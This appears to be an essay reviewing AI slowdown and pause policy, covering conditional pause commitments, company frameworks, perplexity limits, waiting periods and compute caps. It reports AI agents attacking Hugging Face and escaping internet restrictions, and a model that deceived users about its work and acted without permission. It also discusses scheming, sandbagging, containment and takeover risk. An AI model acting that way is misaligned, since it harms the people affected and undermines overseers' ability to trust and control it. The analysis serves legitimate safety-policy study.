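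Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the attack "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and said that developers might have to pace AI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few agents stealing answers and had been wrong about the scale of the attack and the agents' goals and cooperation. She now feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a subjective judgment, and it depends on later steps in which agents would secretly gain control of an AI company. Her more useful warning is that these agents were hardly trying to hide from people. More careful agents might not provide such a clear sign.

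In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, another writer became more confident that companies cannot regulate themselves. The incident did not push everyone towards a halt. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a writer who had advocated a pause became more wary of one after talking with an opponent, but still favoured planning a slowdown in advance.

In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) grants that there are reasons for concern but thinks people are underselling the case for optimism. He compares the incident to removing the seat belts and airbags from cars and then being shocked that crash-test dummies die. The comparison is fair for judging the risk from products that still have their safeguards, but less useful for judging alignment, since testers remove safeguards to find out what the system does without them.

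These reactions suggest that the incident changed people's sense of urgency more than their view of how hard alignment is, but they come from people who chose to publish them, so they do not measure opinion in the field. The incident also did not change American policy much, since President Trump was still rejecting a slowdown two months later.

### Probably safe, but unable to show it

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research member of the investigating team, had earlier considered whether companies could show that AI is safe once it outperforms the best human experts at practically all intellectual work. If somebody builds such a system within four years, he thinks there is less than a 20% chance that companies can show that the total risk of it causing an existential catastrophe is at most about 0.25% over the company's lifetime. His argument applies even if alignment turns out to be easy.

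The main obstacle to knowing whether alignment is hard is scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals. Greenblatt points out that there could be an 80% chance that scheming is not a problem, yet no way to tell whether it is. A company might then be probably safe but unable to demonstrate it.

Greenblatt also considers a lucky case, to which he gives about a 15% chance, where experiments, the system's design and its behaviour all point away from scheming. Even then, he might lower his estimate of the chance of scheming only to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would take further evidence about 13 times likelier if the system were safe than if it were scheming. A company might get it by showing that it could contain the system even if it were scheming. But he thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that reducing risk tenfold this way is infeasible with the resources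 a company could spare, and about a 25% chance that even a fourfold reduction is.

AI help would not necessarily close the gap. In an optimistic scenario, Greenblatt imagines AI tripling the speed of research for one year and multiplying it by ten for another. He assumes delays and other difficulties would halve the benefit, leaving safety researchers with about six extra years of work. Most of that gain would come from the more capable systems, and the company would also have to establish that those systems were honest. His figures are personal estimates. He thinks other respected AI safety experts see roughly the same chance of scheming, and that even an expert two to four times more optimistic would not expect to rule it out with confidence.

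The same uncertainty makes it hard to use a halt well. Suppose ten worlds look identical to a government, but eight are safe and two are dangerous. It will halt development in all ten if it requires 99.75% confidence in safety, and in none if it halts only when danger is more likely than not. No threshold would make it halt in only the two dangerous worlds unless researchers found evidence that distinguishes them from the safe ones.

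Greenblatt is less enthusiastic about tests that can only support a claim of safety, because he doubts that a bad result would change what companies do. He sees more value in work that could produce clear evidence of danger. If a halt is held in reserve, people outside the company would also need to get that evidence while they could still act on it. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and reported the attack to the FBI, but did not know that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

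## Pauses that depend on safety tests

A conditional pause commitment is a promise or rule, made in advance by a company or government, that development will stop if a test shows danger or safeguards fall short. It combines the two hedges because it needs both research to develop the test and the capacity to halt development when the conditions for stopping are met.

A commitment to pause based on safety tests has five parts. The trigger is the test result or event that activates the rule, for example a model that can break into well-defended computers unaided. The required safeguard is what the developer must have in place by then, such as security good enough to stop thieves copying the model. The judge is whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the safeguard is adequate. The penalty is what the developer must stop doing if the safeguard is inadequate, usually training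 or releasing the model. The condition for resuming determines when the penalty ends.

Pauses that depend on safety tests appeal to people who disagree about how hard alignment is. Those who think it is easy expect the tests to go well and the rule to barely slow development, while those who think it is hard expect the tests to go badly and the rule to stop development. Both groups can support the same rule without settling their disagreement, provided they trust the tests.

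Suppose a company in a hard world is about to build a system that nobody can control. Let *d* be the chance that its tests detect the danger, and *e* the chance that the company then really stops. The commitment works with probability

*d* × *e*.

If the tests would catch the danger 20% of the time (*d*) and the company would obey a bad result 90% of the time (*e*), the commitment works 18% of the time. Both numbers are invented. Raising *d* by ten percentage points would add nine points, while raising *e* by ten would add only two. For a company with excellent tests and little willingness to stop, raising *e* would help more. Whether the next pound is better spent on research or enforcement therefore depends on which is weaker. The formula covers only one company, and a rival that has promised nothing can still build the system.

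### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first well-known commitment of this kind from a frontier developer. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level specified the protections that models with a given degree of capability would need. If Anthropic's models reached a level before those protections were ready, the company would pause the training of more powerful models until they were. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. It also put off writing the requirements for the most dangerous levels, which matter most if alignment is hard.

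The pledge to pause lasted just under two and a half years. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Carlsmith makes a similar point about companies that drop out of the race. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, so anyone could have foreseen the pressure that led it to drop the pledge.

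The new condition removes most of the old promise. According to Lotz, Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that pauses only when it has a significant lead will therefore seldom pause, and never for long. If alignment is hard, the company would also need to pause in the years when the race is closest.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A system with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A system with Critical capability could open new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it. The framework puts several dangers directly relevant to hard alignment in a separate research category without firm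 thresholds, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI's firm commitments therefore cover a model's capabilities much more than its goals.

An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's management decides. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one like it may add little risk, so OpenAI could often argue that it had met this condition. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could loosen the rules for all the others.

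### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, Axios reported. In September, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost".

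Accidents caused both pauses. No published threshold required them, and OpenAI decided for itself when it could resume. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop its most important work at short notice, which some people had doubted. They are weaker evidence about conditional commitments, because a company that stops after an accident has already missed the warning that a test should have given.

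The case closest to a working commitment is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in late September not to release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

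In this case a test found misalignment and OpenAI gave up a product because of it, but it gave up little. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, and OpenAI hoped to build later models from the same base model with further training. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company has reason to withhold a product its customers would dislike even without a safety commitment.

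The test also compared the new model with the old one. Such a comparison catches a sudden decline, but any model as bad as its predecessor passes, and the result gives no reason to think the predecessor was safe enough. If alignment is hard, the models to worry about are those that deceive people without failing the test.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September for a different kind of trigger. The developer would have to make a good argument that a training run is safe before starting it. Without one, the run would not go ahead, even if no test had given a bad result. This matters if alignment is hard, because a model that hides its goals would not produce bad results.

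The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for completing tasks. People and AI agents would check the training data for tasks that reward cheating. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set levels at which this would block further progress. The automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide that reasoning. Developers would keep records that nobody can alter, and a monitoring system could automatically pause a run and alert a member of staff. The guidelines do not cover use of the finished model, inside or outside the company.

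OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It names the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that people at more than one level could refuse. He would also treat a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if the safeguards stop it. He thinks OpenAI's list of measures is well worth carrying out, but doubts that all of them together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

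By November the company had put some of this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by the public, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

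A safety case based on containment can hold up even if alignment is hard, because it does not have to show that the model's goals are good. It can do so at least until the model is capable enough to escape or to persuade somebody to let it out. A case for a more capable system would have to show that the system is aligned, and Greenblatt thinks companies probably could not show this even if it were true. Strictly applied, the rule would then halt development indefinitely. Companies unwilling to accept that would have to lower the standard.

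### A limit based on prediction

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants all developers to share a trigger. In November, his *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) proposed basing it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Most later stages draw out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining.

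Suppose a test passage has *N* tokens, and the model gave the *i*-th token a probability of *pᵢ* before seeing it. The log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

and the perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models have gone from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%.

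Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models to be harder to audit and better at recognising tests by then. He therefore proposes that developers agree not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to monitoring written reasoning. This sets a clear condition for resuming, which depends on a research result. But Business Standard notes that he did not specify the first limit or when it would start.

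Perplexity has one advantage over the compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty, which weaken every year as algorithms improve. It measures the result of training, so a more efficient algorithm does not get around a limit based on it. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, in a comment that appears in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

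Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. Pachocki admits, in a list that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that reasoning step by step greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. A perplexity limit would have registered hardly any of the progress in between, including the shift to models that reason before answering. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so the measure may track progress better over the next few years than it did over the last few. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Pachocki expects perplexity to fall more slowly as models approach it, while each small drop brings a larger increase in ability, which would make it very hard to set the right limit.

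Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,000 for both. A model that splits the passage into 1,250 tokens scores 0.8, while one that splits it into 1,600 scores 0.625 and appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7.

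Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion, but companies would still need to test on the same text, one that none of them had trained on. Under a limit, developers would want their models to look worse than they are, the opposite of their usual incentive, so each would prefer the hardest text and the most unfavourable way of counting. An outside body would therefore have to run the test. According to TechCrunch, the values OpenAI published come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot currently verify them.

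Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They think the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitoring, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

Their other principle goes further by limiting how intelligent AI may become relative to people even if it is perfectly aligned, since something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." Such a limit would apply even if alignment were easy, so nobody would have to prove that alignment is hard before imposing it. Developers would have to give up some safe systems, a loss that Bostrom's calculation weighs. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence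 Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a great deal. Enforcement is among the missing details. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI had stressed in an earlier proposal for international standards that the standards would not automatically require licences or government approval for new models.

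### Amodei's principles and the waiting period

On the same day, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, would check that its safeguards work as it claims. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The fifth principle, pacing, would let the government block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would turn the conditional pause commitment into law, with a government agency as judge.

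Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait would begin even if the model had failed no tests. The delay would give people time to test the model before it helps build its successor, which is when a misaligned model would have its best chance to pass on its goals.

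A waiting period is also attractive as insurance, as the AI Futures Project described in July. If AI contributes little to research, a company denied the newest model for three months loses little. If AI is driving research very fast, the same wait slows the company a great deal. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development can therefore accept the rule expecting to lose little.

Anthropic has begun with a smaller version. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It had also planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but postponed this until January, a delay of six weeks or more, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said that the delay was a precaution, not a response to any incident, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

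thezvi supports all of this but doubts that the rules would bite. He does not see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not game, and he notes that Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy a Californian law alongside its own policy. He also reports that evaluators have received less access than the companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

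### How much time these measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimated the delays with its AI Futures Model, a simulation in which progress depends on computing power and the work of people and AI systems. Its researchers choose forecasts of how AI would develop without restrictions, run the model with and without a given rule, and compare the dates at which AI reaches certain milestones.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Milestone |
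|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's delay to pretraining** | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| **A 14-day wait after each improvement** | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| **A 60–90-day wait after each improvement** | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| **A 15% cap on compute for improving capabilities** | About a year | The intelligence explosion |

The figures in the first three rows are Lifland's medians, and the ranges around them are very wide. He assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The delays grow for later milestones. The longer wait would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and the 14-day wait would postpone it by about four weeks.

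Waiting to use a new model delays a company's research by less than the length of the wait, because the company can keep using its previous model. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose the newest model doubles the speed of research and the previous model makes it 1.5 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, the company does 21 days' worth of unaided research instead of 28, and needs another three and a half days at the faster speed to catch up. A 75-day wait delays it by about 19 days. The delay recurs with each new model, so three 75-day waits would delay the company by almost two months in total.

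The pretraining delay achieves so little in the simulation because the rest of the company's research continues. Staff can use the six weeks to improve their methods, which will make the run that starts in January better. Lifland suspects that the model slightly understates the effect. Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", but he was comparing them with the gap between competing companies. A delay can substantially weaken a company's position against its competitors and barely change when the industry reaches a dangerous level.

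The one-year delay in the last row comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Under their proposal, a company would log every job its chips run, classify each one by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute devoted to improving capabilities from about two-thirds to a fifth, and serving customers then takes up about half. They estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress they expect once AI automates AI research.

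They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's halt. They also say they have little confidence in any single detail. The project's staff want much stronger measures than the companies propose, and its model makes the companies' measures look weak, so estimates from someone without that stake would be useful. The ranking is still plausible, because a cap slows experiments and training continuously, while postponing a single run slows one part of the work once.

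### The case against waiting for a bad result

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also published by the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that safety cases are the wrong trigger for now. He imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, and thinks stopping only when it predicts harm would still be a mistake. Thieves could steal the methods behind an undeployed model, and the company might be unable to stop as quickly as it expects. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. He also argues that other countries would find a promise to stop later less convincing than a slowdown now.

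Westover says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgments while companies pressed them to approve, so dangerous development would probably continue "with a stamp of approval". He also worries that a regulator could use such judgments to favour one company over another. As a stopgap, he proposes that the government restrict compute for AI research or forbid companies to use models less than six months old for that research. Meanwhile, researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment and governments would seek an international ban.

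The best reply comes from the same project, which argued in July that a *well-run* system of safety cases would be better than holding capability research to a constant share of compute. A constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and the AI systems can do useful safety research. A safety case can also require more specific action than slowing down. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company should withdraw the model and find a remedy, and a compute cap would not require either.

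Under the July proposal, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible takeover, and the government would set a limit. The project's illustrative limit is about 1% a month for each company. Three companies that each ran this risk for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a takeover. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows an aircraft a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and a takeover would be a far greater loss than a plane crash. The project says that it is highly uncertain how hard alignment is. In its example, assessors put the chance of a takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at around 40% if the limit applies and the United States stays ahead of China.

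Such a limit is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. If assessors cannot tell 1% from 10%, a company will find one who says 1%. The project accepted in July that its preferred system needs competent assessors who do not yet exist, and that a poor version could displace rules that are harder to game. Westover is writing about what to do before those assessors exist, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to.

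Compute caps also require judgment, because somebody has to decide which research improves capabilities, and much research improves both capabilities and safety. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot draw this boundary precisely. On a companion website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that their basic accounting method would not withstand companies trying to cheat, though extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. To get around the problem of definition, the July proposal would make companies publish the code and results of all research that counts as safety work. A company that did capability research under that label would pay for the computing and give the benefit to its competitors.

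As insurance, a cap and a conditional pause differ most in when companies have to give up research. Under a cap, they give it up whether alignment is easy or hard. A conditional pause requires them to give up little unless a model fails a test, but it offers no protection if the tests miss the danger. The less able tests are to reveal that alignment is hard, the better a cap looks. Given the evidence from 2026 that models are recognising more of their tests and revealing less of their reasoning, a modest cap or waiting period is the safer choice. It would also give assessors time to improve, and it could be used alongside safety cases. Lifland agrees with Amodei that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, even though disputes about how dangerous it is seem unavoidable.

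### Who can check, and what happens when it costs something

Outsiders can check very little of what companies have promised. A software developer points out on the blog Tech Trenches that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see when it starts. The best outside evidence of the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares, which mentions a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the blogger believes something was delayed.

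The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and itself decides which work qualifies. As the blogger notes, Amodei's essay mentions that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt, but it does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a log. Larsen and Dean's accounting could fill this gap, because verified records of every job would let a company show which ones used the new model. Without such records, even an honest company cannot prove that it waited, and its rivals have no reason to wait too.

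Companies were inconsistent when their commitments became hard to keep. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause rather than risk having to honour it while facing close competitors. Yet, according to Tech Trenches, it also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in September, even though a rival might have gained from it. The companies have therefore made real sacrifices, but each chose when to begin and when it had done enough, whereas a promise that others can enforce has to work even when the company would choose differently.

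Governments have begun to claim that role. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had safeguards that a third party had approved, though thezvi does not know whether the case has merit. Amodei's November principles would give an agency the power to stop training. But Tech Trenches describes a much narrower draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional staff in October. Only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model under that draft, and it would have had to show that more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, was imminent. Evidence that a model was secretly misaligned would rarely meet that standard before the model had done something terrible.

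## What a halt would have to produce

A company that pauses because a model failed a test can resume once a better version passes, but governments that stopped all frontier development would have no obvious point at which to restart, because nobody can yet say what a solution to alignment would look like. Delay alone would not make anyone safer, so for a halt to work as insurance against hard alignment, it has to produce something people lacked when it began, such as an alignment method that works on highly capable AI, or researchers better able to find one.

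### When governments should lift the limits

Proposals for a halt usually describe the restrictions at length and how to lift them only briefly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on how to lift them. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, imagines that the NATO countries and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, then raise the cap in steps. The question is what should trigger each step.

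Governments might sign such an agreement for different reasons. Finke mentions AI systems that escape human control and could cause extinction, military AI that undermines deterrence, misuse such as engineered pandemics, and economic harm such as unemployment. A government worried about jobs and one worried about extinction would disagree about when the agreement had succeeded. Past treaties offer little help, since none of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed defines the success that would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

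Finke then compares seven possible conditions for relaxing the limits on four criteria. Accuracy means that the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability means that everyone can tell whether somebody has met it. The other two criteria are how much freedom each country keeps to change its mind, and whether similar conditions have worked before. Finke gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least.

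| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (a permanent ban)** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| **A fixed time limit** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **A country withdraws after extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **A single global AI project exists** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
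| **Progress in preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **A new body sets the conditions later** | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The middling accuracy rating for an absence of incidents seems too high if alignment is hard. The systems in use during a halt would be too weak to do the worst damage, so we would learn little about stronger systems from ten years without an incident. Finke concedes much of this and adds that someone who wanted to prolong the halt could deliberately cause an incident.

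Preparedness, which includes alignment research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate. The rating assumes that experts can recognise when there has been enough progress. One possible test is whether a capable system can withstand determined attempts to extract harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours on such a system and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Even a reliable version of this test would measure only resistance to misuse, so a misaligned system could pass it. Other candidates are a mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, or a complete account of the concepts a network uses to reach its answers. Nobody can supply either for a frontier model, and Finke does not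 recommend any of the three.

Finke recommends imposing limits first and deciding later on the conditions for lifting them. While the limits were in force, a new international body would spend five years working out conditions that cover uncontrolled AI, misuse and social disruption. The precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, although its members committed to research first and agreed binding limits two years later. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave at four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider obtaining enough chips to catch up.

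The arrangement is weakest if alignment is hard. Experts might well still disagree after five years, and a government eager to resume could refuse to extend the limits. Limits that stayed in place until members agreed to relax them would be better insurance. But one stubborn government could then keep them in place forever, which worries people such as Belrose, who fears a halt more than she fears hard alignment.

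### Who would do the research

Proposals for ending a halt differ mainly in who would do the work. Under MIRI's proposal, people would do nearly all of it. Finke reports that Scher and colleagues name three conditions for ending their agreement: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious, monitored global development project. Until then, researchers could develop theory and study existing models but could not train larger ones or look for ways to make general-purpose AI more capable.

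If today's researchers are not good enough to solve the problem, extra years might not be enough. Human intelligence enhancement would therefore aim to produce better researchers, perhaps by altering embryos, editing genes in adult brains or connecting brains to computers. A co-author of an earlier proposal for adult gene editing, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, calls that proposal far too optimistic but thinks genetic engineering before birth will probably work within a couple of decades.

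Kokotajlo left human intelligence enhancement out of Plan S, his project's sketch of MIRI's halt. He points out that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent and are racing anyway, so enhanced researchers might build superintelligence sooner. A world could also prepare in other ways, such as better public reasoning or reliable lie detectors. His critic replies that if everyone's IQ had been 45 points lower, nobody would have noticed the danger, so a similar rise might reveal options that nobody sees now. Kokotajlo accepts that raising the whole population's IQ by that much would be a far bigger change, but thinks it would take at least 40 years.

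If the enhancement technique took 20 years to develop and the enhanced children began research at 20, even a small group of them would start about 40 years into the halt. Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that an international slowdown deal collapses or becomes badly weakened within five years, with outright collapse accounting for about half of that. If the rate of outright collapse stayed constant, the deal would have only a 17–21% chance of lasting 40 years without collapsing. Treaties can become more stable over time, however. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, and North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn. Supporters of enhancement therefore have to expect a halt on AI to be as durable as nuclear non-proliferation, even though AI models are far easier to copy than bombs.

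Plan A would have AI systems do the alignment research. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, Kokotajlo says that ten years of research by people alone would probably not be enough, because some failures stay hidden until it is too late and developers might have to stop and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence. He thinks it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years. Governments would therefore let companies train models up to the level of top experts before pausing.

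The 2040 date is not a deadline. Astral Codex Ten explains that once people could prove the AI systems were aligned, they would give the systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that nobody could break the agreement by force. Human leaders would still make policy. The systems could then take until 2100 to make superintelligence safe if they needed to. Kokotajlo gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening and, if it does happen, a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe. Overall, he thinks "we are not going to solve these problems in time."

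Some critics prefer MIRI's simpler halt because Plan A requires officials to keep judging which new models are safe, year after year, across many companies. One critic doubts that alignment research is held back by the kind of work AI does well. Lifland agrees that a simple halt is harder to get wrong at the start, but thinks researchers would gain less from it if it collapsed early. If both deals failed after three years, researchers under Plan A would have had three years of help from improving AI.

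A permanent ban would not require solving alignment. Finke cites a 2023 proposal by Anthony Aguirre that humanity should never build AI above certain levels of capability. Alignment research would then matter mainly for weaker systems and in case the ban failed. Even a permanent ban could end under international law, because the members of a treaty with no end date can still agree to dissolve it. A fundamental change that nobody foresaw could also end it, and Finke suggests that a non-member country close to building more advanced AI might count. Alignment researchers would be needed if the ban failed, but they would remain available only if someone kept paying for work that officially had no use.

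### Would research stall without new models?

Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would harm the research it was meant to help. Nobody gets a complicated system right on the first attempt, so researchers need to see how a model misbehaves, correct it and test it again. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she considered fairly well aligned already, so they would have little left to learn.

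As historical evidence, she cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI system to test. She thought they had achieved very little. MIRI had admitted that its main efforts failed, and few people still saw much use in assistance games, a programme started by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI system learns a person's goals while trying to help. In her view, these theories may even have done harm by spreading bad ideas. The methods that worked, such as human-feedback training, came from companies with large models.

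The history is less clear than she suggests. Few people worked on alignment before 2020, so the slow progress may have been due as much to a shortage of researchers as to a shortage of models. Christiano's 2016 description of future AI, written without a frontier model, still fits the systems of 2026. Human-feedback training, one of her best examples, began in 2017 with experiments on simple video games and simulated robots, and companies later applied it to large language models. That history supports experimenting, but it doesn't show that researchers always need the strongest model available.

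Later models revealed failures that GPT-4 could hardly have shown. Astra recognises tests far more often than its predecessor did, and about 700 agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* who supports a pause asks whether two to five years of experiments on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could have produced methods that prevented that attack. If not, the commenter writes, there would be almost no hope of aligning a superintelligence at the first attempt, with or without a pause. Nobody has tried the experiment, but researchers could run a rough version by developing methods using only older models and then testing them on Astra.

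A halt that began in late 2026 would also leave researchers with much better material to study than one in 2023 would have. OpenAI does not know why Astra's written reasoning has become less informative, and METR's proposed investigations into how misbehaviour arises could each take months. Researchers could pursue both without waiting for a new model. They would need access to the models, which companies rarely give outsiders, and some experiments would be illegal under MIRI's treaty. For example, nobody could repeat the training of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 with one change to see whether that made it more honest.

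Theoretical work depends even less on new models. ARC proved its 2026 result about untrained networks, and its next challenge is to explain trained models with a few hundred weights. This work doesn't currently need anything that a halt on frontier development would remove. Kosoy's guarantees for learning agents are also mathematical and would be no harder to extend during a halt.

Belrose's argument is strongest at the end of a halt, because testing a method on existing models cannot show whether it works on a more capable one that nobody may build. The commenter who asked about GPT-4o argues that if methods never carry over to the next model, disaster follows with or without a halt, and if they do carry over, extra time is valuable. But a method might still work after one small increase in capability and fail after five. In that case the size of each increase matters as much as the length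 of the halt, and governments should raise the limits slowly, as they would under Plan A.

### What piles up while development stops

Overhang could make that first step very large. Belrose points out that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. If governments then removed the limits at once, developers could jump to much more powerful models, skipping the intermediate ones on which they might have found their mistakes.

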